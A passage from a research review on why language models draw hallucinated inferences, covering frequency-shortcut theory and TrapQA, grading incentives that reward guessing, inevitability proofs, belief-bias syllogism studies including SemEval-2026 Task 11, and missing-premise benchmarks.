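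In their model, a "key" is a feature of the prompt that suggests what kind of question it is, such as the distance or the words "car wash". A "task" is what the language model does with a key, such as choosing transport by distance or working out what a job requires. Hu and colleagues treat the language model as if it weighed every pair of a key and a task and then mixed the answers that the pairs lead to:

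P(answer | prompt) = the sum, over all pairs, of P(key, task | prompt) × P(answer | prompt, key, task)

Each pair has a prior weight, which depends on how common the key is in the training text and how often the task accompanies it. Hu and colleagues then consider just two pairs, the correct one and a more frequent "shortcut", and make these assumptions:

- The prompt makes every other pair negligible.
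- The rest of the prompt does not shift the balance between the two pairs.
- Each pair leads almost only to its own answer, and the shortcut is at least as confident in its answer as the correct pair is.

The odds of the wrong answer against the right one are then at least roughly the ratio of the two prior weights. If the training text links short distances with walking 20 times as often as it links car washes with bringing a car, the model's odds of answering "walk" are about 20 to 1 or more. A further theorem sets a lower bound on the gap between the model's probabilities and an ideal reasoner's, but it adds little because it applies only when the model already gives the wrong answer a higher probability.

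The theorem depends mainly on the assumption that the rest of the prompt does not change the balance between the two keys. This is close to assuming that the model ignores the deciding condition, so the theorem explains which wrong answer appears better than it explains why the condition has no effect. Hu and colleagues think the assumption fits cases where the two keys rarely appeared together in training. If they appeared together more often, the model may have learned how to weigh them.

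They also give a weaker version, in which the prompt can shift the balance only by a limited factor. If the prior favours the shortcut by 50 to 1 and the prompt favours the correct pair by 10 to 1, the shortcut is still favoured by 5 to 1. This version is more useful for thinking about logic, where a premise that rules out a claim should outweigh any prior. A model that treats the premise as evidence of limited strength will assert a contradicted claim if the claim is familiar enough. When the premises neither establish a claim nor rule it out, familiarity can decide the answer unless the model identifies the question as open.

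To test the theory, the group built *TrapQA*. Its larger part has 2,925 questions about pairs of scientists with similar careers. Each question gives a biography that broadly fits both scientists, adds a fact that rules one of them out, and asks for the name of the other. The models had no web access and answered each question twice, once with only the two names to choose from and once with both scientists' profiles in the prompt. Two separate probes tested the models' knowledge of how the deciding fact applied to each scientist.

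| Model and setting | Errors with names only | Share of those errors where both probes were right | Errors with profiles supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, low effort | 23.9% | 60.7% | 0.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, high effort | 6.2% | 36.3% | 0% |
| DeepSeek V3.2, no reasoning | 37.2% | 55.1% | 3.4% |
| DeepSeek V3.2, reasoning | 10.6% | 45.3% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, low effort | 2.5% | 78.1% | 0% |
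| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, high effort | 3.1% | 80.4% | 0% |
| GPT-5.2, low effort | 11.8% | 57.6% | 0% |
| GPT-5.2, high effort | 10.3% | 53.0% | 0% |

Many of the errors therefore occurred even though the model could give the relevant facts when asked for them separately. Errors were still less common when the model knew the facts. At low effort, Claude Sonnet 4.6 erred on 19% of the questions for which it got both probes right and on 40% of the rest.

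The last column is the most important for reasoning from given premises. The errors almost disappeared once the facts were in the prompt. The models apparently struggled mainly to recall and use facts while comparing two people, which a model given all its premises in writing doesn't have to do. So this part of *TrapQA* is only weak evidence about hallucinated inferences.

One result also counts against the simplest form of the theory. If frequency causes the errors, models should err more when the wrong scientist is the more famous of the two, but in every setting they erred less. For GPT-5.2 at high effort, the error rate was 8.2% in those cases and 13.5% in the others. Hu and colleagues conclude that the shortcut is a link between a person and a particular attribute, such as an award, rather than fame in general. That may be right, but they could not measure how often such links occur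 in the training data, so the claim about frequency remains untested. Another possible explanation is that models have learned more about famous people and so are better at using the deciding fact to rule them out.

The smaller part of *TrapQA* has 500 everyday choices like the car wash question. In one, a tester is waiting at a pad to check a trailer's brake battery, and the user asks whether to tow the trailer there or walk over without it. One model recommended walking. Error rates were 3.6% for Gemini, 8.8% for GPT, 16.2% for Claude and 36.4% for DeepSeek without reasoning.

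These questions are closer to reasoning from premises because the prompt contains the deciding condition. But a solver given only the trailer prompt would classify the expected answer as undetermined, because the prompt does not state that the tester needs the trailer to be there. The model failed to supply this missing assumption, which almost any person would supply, and that failure is nearly the opposite of inventing a premise.

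### Grading that rewards guesses

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), mostly from OpenAI, argue that language models are in the same position as students taking an exam, who lose nothing by guessing because a blank answer usually gets no marks. They first explain why models make errors at all, and then why later training fails to remove them.

In the first stage of training, a model learns to imitate a large body of text. Kalai and colleagues prove that this can produce errors even if the text contains none, by linking the ability to write valid statements to the ability to recognise them. Imagine a pile of statements, half of them valid ones from the training text and half plausible errors picked at random. We sort the pile by accepting a statement if the model gives it a probability above 1 divided by the number of possible errors. Then:

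rate of errors in writing ≥ 2 × rate of sorting mistakes − (number of valid statements ÷ number of errors) − miscalibration

Miscalibration here is the difference between the total probability the model assigns to the accepted statements and their true share of the text. Training tends to keep this difference small.

The proof covers two ways that sorting statements into valid ones and errors can go wrong. If we accept an error, the model must have assigned it a fairly high probability, so it will sometimes write that error. If we reject a valid statement, the model assigned it too little probability. A calibrated model must then assign the missing probability to other rejected statements, most of which are errors.

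Birthdays are the standard example. If someone's birthday is not in the training text, nothing distinguishes the right date from the 364 wrong ones. Kalai and colleagues show that if 20% of birthdays appear exactly once in the training text, a model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong after pretraining.

Whether a claim follows from premises depends only on the premises and on rules that are the same for every problem, so it is not arbitrary in this way, and a model could in principle learn the rules. Kalai and colleagues attribute errors on such questions to "poor models". When they asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", it answered 2 or 3 in ten trials, although the prompt contained everything it needed. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 spelled out the word and correctly answered 1.

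A separate bound applies to questions with a fixed set of answers. With the three options True, False and Unknown, the error rate is at least 4/3 of the lowest misclassification rate that any model of the same type could achieve. If that type of model can represent the rules of logic perfectly, the lowest rate is zero and so is the bound. The theory therefore doesn't imply that models must make hallucinated inferences.

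If a test gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", any guess with a chance of being right has a higher expected score than abstaining. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined give no credit for abstaining. Developers use these scores to choose between models and training methods, so they may end up selecting for guessing.

*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), the later version published in *Nature*, gives an example from SimpleQA, a test of 4,326 factual questions. OpenAI's o4-mini answered almost all of them and was wrong more than three quarters of the time. Its accuracy was still slightly higher than that of GPT-5-mini, which made far fewer errors because it often abstained.

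Their remedy is to penalise wrong answers and state the penalty in the question. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points, where t is a threshold between 0 and 1. A model that has probability p of being right can expect a score of

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

The expected score for answering is positive when p(1 − t) > (1 − p)t, which simplifies to p > t, meaning the model's confidence exceeds the threshold. For t = 0.75, the penalty is 0.75/0.25 = 3 points (the 2025 version misprints it as 2). At 80% confidence, the expected score is 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points, so the model should answer. At 70%, it is 0.7 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.2 points, so the model should abstain. The penalty is 1 for a threshold of 0.5 and 9 for a threshold of 0.9. A threshold of 0 carries no penalty, which is ordinary right-or-wrong grading.

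In the 2026 version, the group tried this on SimpleQA with Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. The models abstained more as the penalty for wrong answers rose, but at penalties of 3 and 9 all four still had negative scores and would have done better by never answering. The group also tested a simple fix, in which a model answers twice and abstains if the answers disagree. This reduced GPT-5's accuracy under ordinary grading from 0.49 to 0.42, but raised its score from 0.18 to 0.30 when the prompt stated a penalty of 1. The experiment supports the claim that ordinary grading discourages such fixes, but it does not show that grading caused the models' overconfidence, since the group did not vary the models' training.

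All this applies mainly to facts that a model cannot derive. If it never saw a person's birthday, thinking for longer won't help, and it can only guess or abstain. When the premises entail or contradict a claim, the model can do better by working out the answer, and if it abstains, it misses a conclusion it could have drawn.

Under ordinary grading, a three-way test gives full marks for answering Unknown when the premises leave the claim undetermined. An unsure model can also guess Unknown, which may partly explain why the DeepSeek-V3.2 agent's most common mistake in the error analyses was answering Unknown when the claim was True or False.

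A test with only solvable questions also gives models an incentive to guess. The proof that guessing is always best assumes that every question has a correct answer other than abstaining. A model trained and graded on such questions is not penalized for failing to detect missing information. Experiments that remove a needed premise measure how often models then fail to abstain.

A confidence threshold can fail to prevent a hallucinated inference if it is applied to the model's confidence that a claim is true. In the earlier example, 39 of the 40 people on the night list are employees, so a model might be 97.5% confident that Eli is an employee. That exceeds even a threshold of 0.9, so the model should answer "yes" if the grader will check Eli's actual job. To prevent the hallucinated inference, the threshold has to apply to the model's confidence that the claim follows from the premises,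 which should be close to zero.

### Is hallucination inevitable?

Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024) claim in *Hallucination is Inevitable* that every computable language model will hallucinate, whatever its design or training. They define hallucination as any departure from the single correct answer to a prompt. A computable model is one that a computer program can implement, which includes all real language models.

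Their proof uses a diagonal argument, a method that goes back to Georg Cantor. They list the models, at every stage of their training, as h₀, h₁, h₂ and so on, and all possible prompts as s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on. They then define the correct answer to s₀ as something other than h₀'s output, the correct answer to s₁ as something other than h₁'s output, and so on, so every model is wrong at least once. To make every model wrong infinitely often, they define the correct answer to each prompt so that it also differs from the outputs of all the earlier models in the list.

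This argument is weak when applied to logic because it relies on defining the correct answers so that the models fail, and entailment already has a fixed definition. For logic, Xu and colleagues rely instead on older results about how hard certain problems are. Propositional logic has "and", "or" and "not" but no "every", and one can check entailment in it by trying every combination of true and false. With 30 basic statements, there are more than a billion combinations. No known method is fast in all cases, and none exists if P ≠ NP, an unproved conjecture that most computer scientists believe. In first-order logic, which the office premises use, no program can decide every question of entailment correctly, however long it runs.

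These results apply to inference from given premises, but they concern the hardest cases, and the office problem is easy. They also apply to solvers. Xu and colleagues note that their diagonal theorem doesn't cover models with outside knowledge or symbolic tools, but a model combined with a solver is still a program, so it cannot decide all of first-order logic either. But when Z3 cannot settle a problem, it can return "unknown" without asserting anything false.

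Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, accept the diagonal theorem but deny that it matters in practice. A model could be wrong about infinitely many prompts that almost nobody ever types, such as all those longer than a million words. They prove that the probability of hallucination can be made as close to zero as one likes, given a suitable training method, enough good data and some knowledge of how long prompts tend to be. The data required may be far more than anyone has, because the proof assumes nothing about patterns in the correct answers. They also point out that an unprovable statement doesn't force a model into error. For example, the standard axioms of set theory neither prove nor disprove the continuum hypothesis, a statement about the sizes of infinite sets, and a model can correctly answer that it is undetermined,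 in the sense used here.

Bowen Xu (2025), in *Hallucination is Inevitable for LLMs with the Open World Assumption*, also rejects the diagonal argument, partly because real prompts and answers have limited length and because "I don't know" should not simply count as wrong. He still thinks hallucination is inevitable because models operate in an "open world", where they face new tasks and a future that may not resemble their past. (This is separate from the open-world reading of missing facts.) Developers can correct a model that misremembers its training data, but no finite experience guarantees that a generalization will hold in new cases. He cites Bertrand Russell's turkey, which expects to be fed every day until the day it is slaughtered.

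The turkey's inference is inductive, and a valid deduction can't fail in this way. But a model's skill at deduction may fail to generalize, for instance to problems longer than any in its training data. The open-world argument is therefore a reason to expect errors from a model that learned logic from examples, but not from a solver, which applies fixed rules.

The most direct reply to all the inevitability arguments is that a system can decline to answer. Kalai and colleagues describe a program with a database of questions and answers and a calculator, which answers "I don't know" to everything else and never hallucinates. Xu and colleagues also concede that a model that never answers never hallucinates. Bowen Xu objects that such systems abstain too often, since a system given that 1 + 1 = 2 and that x × 2 = x + x should not answer "I don't know" when asked for 1 × 2. But the answer follows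 from those two facts, so a system that asserts a conclusion only when it has found a proof would answer this question and could still abstain on others. If its formalization is faithful and its solver is correct, it will never make a hallucinated inference, although it will sometimes miss a conclusion that does follow.

### What each account predicts

The papers spell out few of the predictions below, but they follow fairly naturally from the arguments.

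| Change to the experiment | If familiar associations cause the errors | If rewards for guessing cause them | If the problems are too hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace familiar words with invented ones but keep the logical form | Fewer errors | Little change | Little change |
| State a penalty for wrong answers | Little change | More abstentions and fewer errors | Fewer errors only if the model can tell which problems are too hard |
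| Add steps or alternatives to the problem | Little change | More guesses as confidence falls | More errors |
| Ask the same question several times | The same wrong answer each time | Different wrong answers | Could be either |

The association account also predicts that models will tend to accept conclusions that fit common beliefs even when the premises don't support them, and to reject valid conclusions that conflict with those beliefs. Experiments measure this bias by using arguments for which prior belief and logical form favor different answers.

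Hu and colleagues tested methods for detecting wrong answers that a small model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, gave to the scientist questions. Methods based on the model's uncertainty, including disagreement between repeated answers, scored between 0.53 and 0.58, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. These low scores suggest that many of the errors were confident and stable, which fits the association account better than the guessing account. A method that compared the answer with both scientists' profiles scored 0.987.

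The causes can also combine. A hard problem may leave a model unsure, grading may have trained it to answer anyway, and familiarity may then determine which answer it gives. But none of the accounts obviously predicts the invented edge between the last two vertices in the graph-colouring puzzles. No common belief favours an edge between vertices 6 and 7, and the prompt listed every edge, so a model only needed to check the list.

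## Experiments that set prior belief against logical form

The association account predicts that belief sways a model's judgement of logic. Ordinary test questions are a poor test of this prediction because valid arguments often have true conclusions, so a model could score well by ignoring the premises and checking whether the conclusion sounds right.

Researchers therefore vary logic and belief separately, usually with syllogisms. A syllogism has two premises and a conclusion, and each relates two terms using "all", "no", "some" or "some ... not". It is valid if the premises entail the conclusion, and invalid if they contradict it or leave it undetermined. The conclusion can also be believable or unbelievable, which makes four groups. Poddar, Sahoo and Ghosh (2025), in *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives*, give an example of each:

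| | Believable conclusion | Unbelievable conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Valid | All birds have feathers. Robins are birds. Therefore robins have feathers. | All mammals walk. Whales are mammals. Therefore whales walk. |
| Invalid | All flowers need water. Roses need water. Therefore roses are flowers. | All insects need oxygen. Mice need oxygen. Therefore mice are insects. |

The two arguments in each row have the same form, so someone who judged by form alone would treat them alike. A model that accepts the argument about roses but rejects the one about mice must be responding to the content. Psychologists documented this tendency in people in 1983 and call it belief bias or, more broadly, a content effect.

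Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi (2025), in *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility*, measure it by comparing accuracy within each row:

content effect = ½ × [(valid, believable − valid, unbelievable) + (invalid, unbelievable − invalid, believable)]

The result is 0 if belief makes no difference and 1 if belief determines every answer. Only the second bracket concerns hallucinated inferences, because a model that rejects the argument about whales has only missed a valid conclusion.

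The effect of belief has to be measured separately for valid and invalid arguments, as the results of Poddar and colleagues illustrate. They tested 14 models on 160 arguments, most of them syllogisms, and measured how much more accurate the models were when logic and belief agreed than when they conflicted. The gap averaged 10.8 percentage points, ranging from under 2 for the best models to 46.9 for the weakest. But half of the arguments use made-up words such as "blargs", and the study counts their conclusions as unbelievable. Its totals imply that 64 of the 82 "agreeing" arguments are invalid, against only 20 of the 78 "conflicting" ones. A model that answered "invalid" every time would therefore have a gap of 52 points, even though belief had no effect on its answers. The large gaps may be partly due to weak models calling too many arguments invalid.

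### Substituting a random premise

In an early experiment, McKenna, Li and colleagues (*Sources of Hallucination by Large Language Models on Inference Tasks*, 2023) paired premises such as "George Bush was the Governor of Texas" with conclusions such as "George Bush is a politician from Texas". They then replaced each premise with a random one containing the same names, such as "George Bush resided in Texas", so that the conclusion no longer followed. Separately, they asked each model whether the conclusion was true, false or unknown.

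LLaMA-65B wrongly answered "entailed" 1.9 times as often when it treated the conclusion as true, GPT-3.5 2.2 times as often, and PaLM-540B 2.0 times as often. These models are several generations old, so the figures are mainly of historical interest.

When McKenna and colleagues checked the random premises by hand, 9.6% entailed the conclusion and another 3.8% were unclear, so the experiment counted some correct answers as errors. These cases seem unlikely to explain a doubling unless they were concentrated among the conclusions that the models believed. The test also relies on the meanings of words, so it sets belief against an ordinary reading of the premise rather than against logical form alone. A solver would return "undetermined" even for the original Bush example unless it were given the assumption that governors are politicians.

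Changing the names gave further evidence that the models were using memory. When placeholders such as "location X" replaced real names, the models accepted fewer conclusions from random premises, as the association account predicts, but they also identified fewer real entailments. GPT-3.5 identified 92.3% of the real entailments with the original names, 75.7% with placeholders and 55.3% with randomly chosen famous names. Presumably, some of its correct answers had come from recalling familiar facts rather than from inference. Instructing the models to ignore prior knowledge made little difference.

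Two years later, Cheng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Neutralizing Bias in LLM Reasoning using Entailment Graphs*, tried to remove the bias through training. They extracted pairs of phrases from news articles in which one implies the other, such as "was assassinated in" and "died in", and filled them with random names. One example has the premise "Steve Jobs was assassinated in London" and the conclusion "Steve Jobs died in London". Both statements are false, but the conclusion follows from the premise, so remembering the facts doesn't help. The training set had 5,500 inferences of this kind and 5,500 in which the conclusion didn't follow.

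They then repeated the random-premise test. The table shows, in percentage points, how much more often each model answered "entailed" for conclusions it judged true than for the others.

| Model | Before training | With a step-by-step prompt instead | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 33.0 | 22.6 | 13.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 26.0 | 15.1 | 7.6 |
| Llama-3-8B | 23.1 | 13.9 | 6.0 |
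| Llama-3-70B | 19.2 | 16.0 | 8.3 |

The training more than halved the gap in every model and worked better than asking for step-by-step reasoning. The trained models also improved on ordinary inference tests, so they didn't narrow the gap by simply rejecting everything. It is less clear how far the benefit extends, because the training examples and the random-premise test both consist of short sentences that link two names with a phrase. A model could improve on such sentences without improving in general.

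### SemEval-2026 Task 11

SemEval, a series of research competitions on language processing, devoted one of its 2026 tasks to content effects. Entrants received 960 English syllogisms for training, divided almost evenly among the four groups, and then had to judge 191 new ones. One training example is invalid but has a true conclusion. Its premises are that some canines are not fish and that no fish are mammals, and its conclusion is that every canine is a mammal.

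The organisers ranked systems by

score = accuracy ÷ (1 + ln(1 + content effect))

where ln is the natural logarithm and both quantities are in percentage points. With 90% accuracy and no content effect, the score is 90 ÷ (1 + ln 1) = 90. Now suppose a system is right 92.5% of the time when logic and belief agree and 87.5% of the time when they conflict. Its accuracy is still 90%, but its content effect is 5, and its score falls to 90 ÷ (1 + ln 6), or about 32.

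The competition's content effect is broader than the measure above. It averages the absolute values of four differences in accuracy, only two of which compare believable with unbelievable conclusions. The other two compare valid with invalid arguments, so a system that rejects too many arguments gets a high "content effect" even if belief has no influence on it.

*FregeLogic at SemEval 2026 Task 11* (Akinfaderin and Diallo, 2026) used language models to translate the arguments into logic and Z3 to decide whether they were valid. Z3 was right on about 98% of the invalid arguments but only 52% of the valid ones, because a mistranslation usually makes a valid argument invalid and rarely makes an invalid one valid. Believability changed its accuracy by less than four points among either the valid or the invalid arguments, yet its content effect was 26.

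A single error also lowers a perfect score from 100 to about 58. The error reduces accuracy in a group of about 48 arguments by roughly two points, and because that group appears in two of the four differences, the content effect rises to about 1. Kartáč, Onderková and colleagues (2026), in *UFAL-CUNI at SemEval-2026 Task 11*, calculate that a system with 98% accuracy and no bias would be expected to show an effect of about 2.3 from chance alone. According to their simulations, only four submissions had an effect that chance could not easily explain.

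At least nine of the 35 ranked entries got a perfect score. Muhamad, Lopo and colleagues (2026), in *ITLC at SemEval-2026 Task 11*, used Gemini 3 Flash to reduce each argument to bare sentences such as "All B are A". A short program then checked the argument's form against a list of the 24 valid forms out of 256 possible. Fu, He and colleagues (2026), in *YNJTC at SemEval-2026 Task 11*, also scored 100 with a language model and a list. Both systems could decide validity without a general solver because syllogisms have few enough forms to list in a table.

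Other entrants relied on the model's own answers. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *dutirshlee at SemEval-2026 Task 11*, trained a small model on syllogisms in which abstract placeholders replaced the real terms, and compared it with a strong commercial model. The next table shows these results alongside those of two systems that used a solver or theorem prover.

| System | What decides validity | Accuracy | Content effect | Score |
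|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash with a list of valid forms | The list | 100% | 0 | 100 |
| Strong commercial model | The model | 99.48% | 1.06 | 57.68 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | The model | 98.43% | 2.13 | 45.74 |
| Qwen2.5-7B trained with placeholders | The model | 96.34% | 2.15 | 44.86 |
| Vote of five model-and-prompt pairs, with Z3 (on the training data) | The majority, or Z3 after a 3–2 vote | 94.3% | 2.85 | 41.88 |
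| Qwen3-4B with the prover Prover9 | The prover | 95.29% | 3.21 | 39.08 |

The second and third rows look far worse than the first, but the commercial model made one error in 191. Li and colleagues also report a perfect result when their small model overruled the commercial one on a single item. Since the small model made seven errors, the two must have disagreed about eight times, and the perfect result depended on choosing the one disagreement where the small model was right.

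A formal checker didn't guarantee a good score either. The small model with Prover9 did worse than Gemini 3 Flash with no checker, presumably because Gemini is a much stronger model. But the prover did help the small model. When Kartáč and colleagues tested Qwen3-4B on 500 of the training arguments, it was right 84% of the time by itself and 96% with the prover, and its content effect fell from 14.7 to 2.3. When they gave it the finished formulas and asked it to decide validity without the prover, its accuracy was 79% and its content effect was 20.2. The formulas still contained words such as "bird", so translation alone did not remove the content.

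Even a perfect score partly reflects the competition's conventions. Muhamad and colleagues illustrate belief bias with an argument that Gemini 3 Flash accepted but the answer key marks as invalid, "No bikes are cars; all bikes are vehicles; therefore, some vehicles are bikes." The competition follows Aristotle in assuming that every class has at least one member. Under that assumption, the conclusion follows from the second premise, so Gemini was right by the definition of entailment used here. The argument fails only the formal definition of a syllogism, because "bikes" appears in both premises and the conclusion.

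### Validity and plausibility inside the model

Bertolazzi and colleagues investigated how belief influences a model's judgements about logic. Behaviour alone can't show this, so they examined the models' activations, the lists of numbers that a model computes at each layer as it processes text. They studied ten models from the Qwen2.5, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families, using 1,280 syllogisms about categories such as labradors, dogs and canines.

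They located "validity" by a simple subtraction. At each layer, they recorded the activations just before the model gave its answer, then averaged them separately for the arguments it judged valid and those it judged invalid:

validity direction = average when judged valid − average when judged invalid

They found a "plausibility" direction in the same way, by showing the model conclusions on their own and asking whether each was true or false. To test a direction, they added it to or subtracted it from the activations while the model was answering. Doing this in the late layers reversed nearly all of the model's judgements on the matching task.

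The two directions were similar. Their cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones, was between about 0.5 and 0.64 in the two models the study examines most closely. Directions for two other yes-or-no distinctions, such as harmful versus harmless requests, had cosine similarities of −0.17 to 0.13 with the validity direction.

Each direction also affected the model's judgements on the other task. At some late layers, shifting the activations along the plausibility direction reversed most of the model's judgements about validity. Shifting them along the validity direction changed which statements it called true. So changing how the model represents truth can cause it to change its verdict on an argument.

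These results do not establish that the overlap causes belief bias in normal use. The validity direction comes from the model's own judgements, which were already biased. The accuracies reported for Qwen2.5-32B imply that about 70% of the arguments it judged valid had plausible conclusions, compared with about 35% of those it judged invalid. Subtracting one group's average from the other's therefore captures some of the difference in plausibility. Across models and prompts, the content effect was larger when the directions matched more closely, but this may be partly because stronger bias mixes more plausibility into the validity direction. The late layers also prepare the answer, so some of the overlap may come from the similarity between the words "valid" and "true".

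When the models wrote out a reasoning trace, the content effect shrank sharply, but the two directions stayed about as similar as before. The similarity therefore can't be due only to biased judgements, and it can't be enough on its own to produce a large bias. Perhaps the models work out the answer in the trace before the similarity can affect it, but the study did not examine activations during the trace.

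Bertolazzi and colleagues also reduced the bias directly, by adding the average difference between activations on the validity task and on the plausibility task. In Qwen2.5-32B, the content effect fell from 0.348 to 0.072, while accuracy rose only from 81.6% to 82.2%. The change mostly spread the model's mistakes more evenly over the four groups, and their total number stayed about the same.

They suggest that the overlap arises because models are trained on few valid arguments with false premises, and so learn to treat validity and truth as much the same thing. This is plausible, but they did not test it on training data.

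### With and without a reasoning trace

The same study shows most clearly what a trace changes. The table gives the percentage of arguments in each group that two models accepted as valid.

| Group | Qwen2.5-32B, no trace | Qwen2.5-32B, trace | Qwen3-14B, no trace | Qwen3-14B, trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, believable | 100% | 98.7% | 97.3% | 95.3% |
| Valid, unbelievable | 60.9% | 93.1% | 60.9% | 92.5% |
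| Invalid, believable | 32.5% | 13.4% | 9.2% | 0.9% |
| Invalid, unbelievable | 2.0% | 0% | 2.9% | 0.1% |
| Content effect | 0.348 | 0.096 | 0.213 | 0.014 |

The last two groups contain the hallucinated inferences. Without a reasoning trace, Qwen2.5-32B accepted almost a third of the invalid arguments with believable conclusions and one in fifty of those with unbelievable conclusions. Most of the content effect in Qwen3-14B, a newer reasoning model, came from the opposite error of rejecting valid arguments with absurd conclusions. With a trace, Qwen3-14B had almost no belief bias left.

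Asking a model to reason step by step doesn't always help. In *FregeLogic*, Llama 4 Maverick's content effect rose from 3.8 to 10.1 when its worked examples included step-by-step reasoning. *Abstract Activation Spaces for Content-Invariant Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) describes reasoning traces that look logical but justify whichever answer fits common knowledge. That study limited the reasoning and answer together to 512 tokens. Without training to reason, a short explanation may only justify the model's first impression, which would be consistent with the better results of models that have had such training.

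Among the newest models tested on syllogisms, the effect of prior belief is close to the smallest these tests can detect. Without a separate checker, Gemini 3 Flash showed an effect of 2.13 points, about what chance would produce at its accuracy, and at least one of its few answers marked wrong was arguably correct. The strongest models of late 2026 would probably do at least as well, although nobody seems to have published their results on the four groups.

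### Beyond two premises

A model with a near-perfect score on syllogisms may still show belief bias in longer arguments. A syllogism has a single step, and the prompt asks directly whether that step is valid. In a long argument, the model chooses its own intermediate conclusions and isn't asked to check each one, so even a small bias could matter. If a model accepted 1% of invalid but believable steps and had 50 independent chances to accept one in each argument, it would accept at least one in about 40% of arguments.

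Syllogisms also leave out much of ordinary reasoning, such as choices between alternatives, rules with exceptions, and irrelevant information. The competition tested the effect of irrelevant information by adding unneeded premises. Without a checker, Gemini 3 Flash's accuracy fell from 98.4% to 95.8% in English, and to 87.0% when the arguments were also in several languages. Its measured content effect rose to 5.0 and 7.3, respectively. The test sets were again small, and a model may pick the wrong premises for reasons unrelated to belief.

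Ozeki, Ando and colleagues (2025), in *Normative Reasoning in Large Language Models*, found content effects in reasoning about what is obligatory, permitted, certain or possible. Their problems include premises that contradict common sense, such as "It is not certain that fire needs oxygen", and versions with invented words. So the bias is not limited to reasoning with "all" and "some", though most of these problems are also only one or two steps long.

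Current syllogism scores may be too reassuring, and the best evidence for this comes from arguments that change over several turns. *DERELAB* (2026) gives models new evidence that conflicts with an earlier conclusion and checks whether they revise it. It found significant confirmation bias, a tendency to stick with the earlier belief, in 17 of 19 combinations of model and reasoning type. On its measure, where 0 means no bias, GPT-5.1 scored 0.94 for rules with exceptions and 0.25 for simpler reasoning about categories.

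GPT-5-mini correctly identified that the new evidence weakened the conclusion in 95% of the relevant turns, but it gave the correct revised answer in only 20%. Extended reasoning suppressed the bias in Qwen3-32B. Unlike the bias toward believable syllogisms, this one comes from a belief established earlier in the conversation rather than in training. It is probably closer to what happens in a long argument, where a model has to retract a conclusion it has already stated.

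## Experiments with a missing premise

Deleting a premise that the answer needs turns a solvable question into a test of abstention. The test shows whether the model points out the gap, fills it with a stated assumption, or supplies the missing fact without saying so. The model has to detect the problem unprompted, whereas in syllogism tests it is asked whether a conclusion follows.

*AbstentionOPSD* (Li and Gu, 2026) uses a question about a payphone. A call costs $0.25 a minute, the price drops to $0.20 after 16 minutes, and the model has to work out the cost of a 36-minute call. The answer is 16 × 0.25 + 20 × 0.20 = $8. Li and Gu then delete the sentence that gives the initial rate. If r is that rate in dollars, the call costs 16r + 4. The statement "The call costs $8" is now undetermined, because the call costs $8 if r is 0.25 but $8.80 if r is 0.30. The remaining premises still entail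 that the call costs more than $7.20, because a price can only drop to $0.20 from a higher one.

### Five kinds of response

*Ask, Condition or Abstain* (Tong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) sorts responses to such questions into five categories and gives each a score. The table applies these categories to the payphone question.

| Category | What a model might write | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Silent hallucination | "The call costs $8." | 0 |
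| Explicit assumption | "I'll assume the first 16 minutes cost $0.25 each. The call costs $8." | 25 |
| Abstention | "There isn't enough information to answer." | 50 |
| Conditional formulation | "The call costs 16r + 4 dollars, where r is the initial rate." | 75 |
| Active elicitation | "What is the rate for the first 16 minutes?" | 100 |

Only the answer that assumes the initial rate without saying so is plainly a hallucinated inference, because it relies on an invented premise. Stating the assumption makes it a bridging assumption, and the premises entail that the call costs $8 if the initial rate is $0.25. Tong and colleagues still treat that response as a failure. Their scores measure how useful a response is, so a low average is not a direct measure of how often models make hallucinated inferences.

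The Missing-Premise Benchmark has 274 questions. To make each one, a language model graphed the solution to a complete problem, showing which conditions each step uses. The model then removed or altered a condition on the path to the answer and rewrote the problem so that it still read naturally. Three human experts checked the questions.

In one of the original problems, five girls sit in a row, and clues about who is next to whom put Rekha in the middle. The altered version gives only the clue that Rekha is sitting with Shalini and Neetu, but a model still named a girl in the middle. Another original defines [n] as the sum of the factors of n and asks for 11. The factors of 11 add up to 12 and those of 12 to 28, so the answer is 28. The altered version defines [n] only for numbers below 10, which leaves [11] without a value, but the model answered as if nothing had changed. Many people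 would probably do the same, assuming the restriction was a mistake.

GPT-5 scored highest of the models listed, at 20.1, and the others scored between 4.1 and 12.3. A model that abstained every time would have scored 50. These figures are rough, because the published scores for each type of alteration are inconsistent with the totals.

Deleting a sentence from a problem doesn't always make it unanswerable. Li and Gu print two problems from their "unanswerable" pool that have definite answers. In the first, the task is to find the largest angle of a triangle in which one angle is twice the smallest and another is three times the smallest. The angles add up to 180 degrees, so they are 30, 60 and 90 degrees, and the answer is 90. In the second, someone with seven bags of coins finds another bag holding 53, and can then divide all the coins, more than 200 in total, equally among eight bags.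 The task is to find the smallest number of coins the person could have started with. The smallest multiple of 8 above 200 is 208, and subtracting the 53 found coins gives 155.

Both problems come from a collection called MiP-Overthinking, which also supplied many of the test questions in two of the studies below. Some of the answers counted as failures in those studies may therefore be correct. A solver could catch such cases, because a question lacks a needed premise only if two situations fit the remaining premises and give different answers.

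Professional questions are harder to edit in this way because they rely so much on convention. In *RealFin* (Dai, Lin and colleagues, 2026), two annotators manually removed conditions such as the applicable accounting standard or the asset valuation method from finance exam questions. In one printed example, a question about a bond no longer contains enough information to work out how far yields will fall. GPT-5.1-mini chose a quarter of a percentage point and gave its confidence as 85. However, all four options were numbers, so the format pushed the model to pick one.

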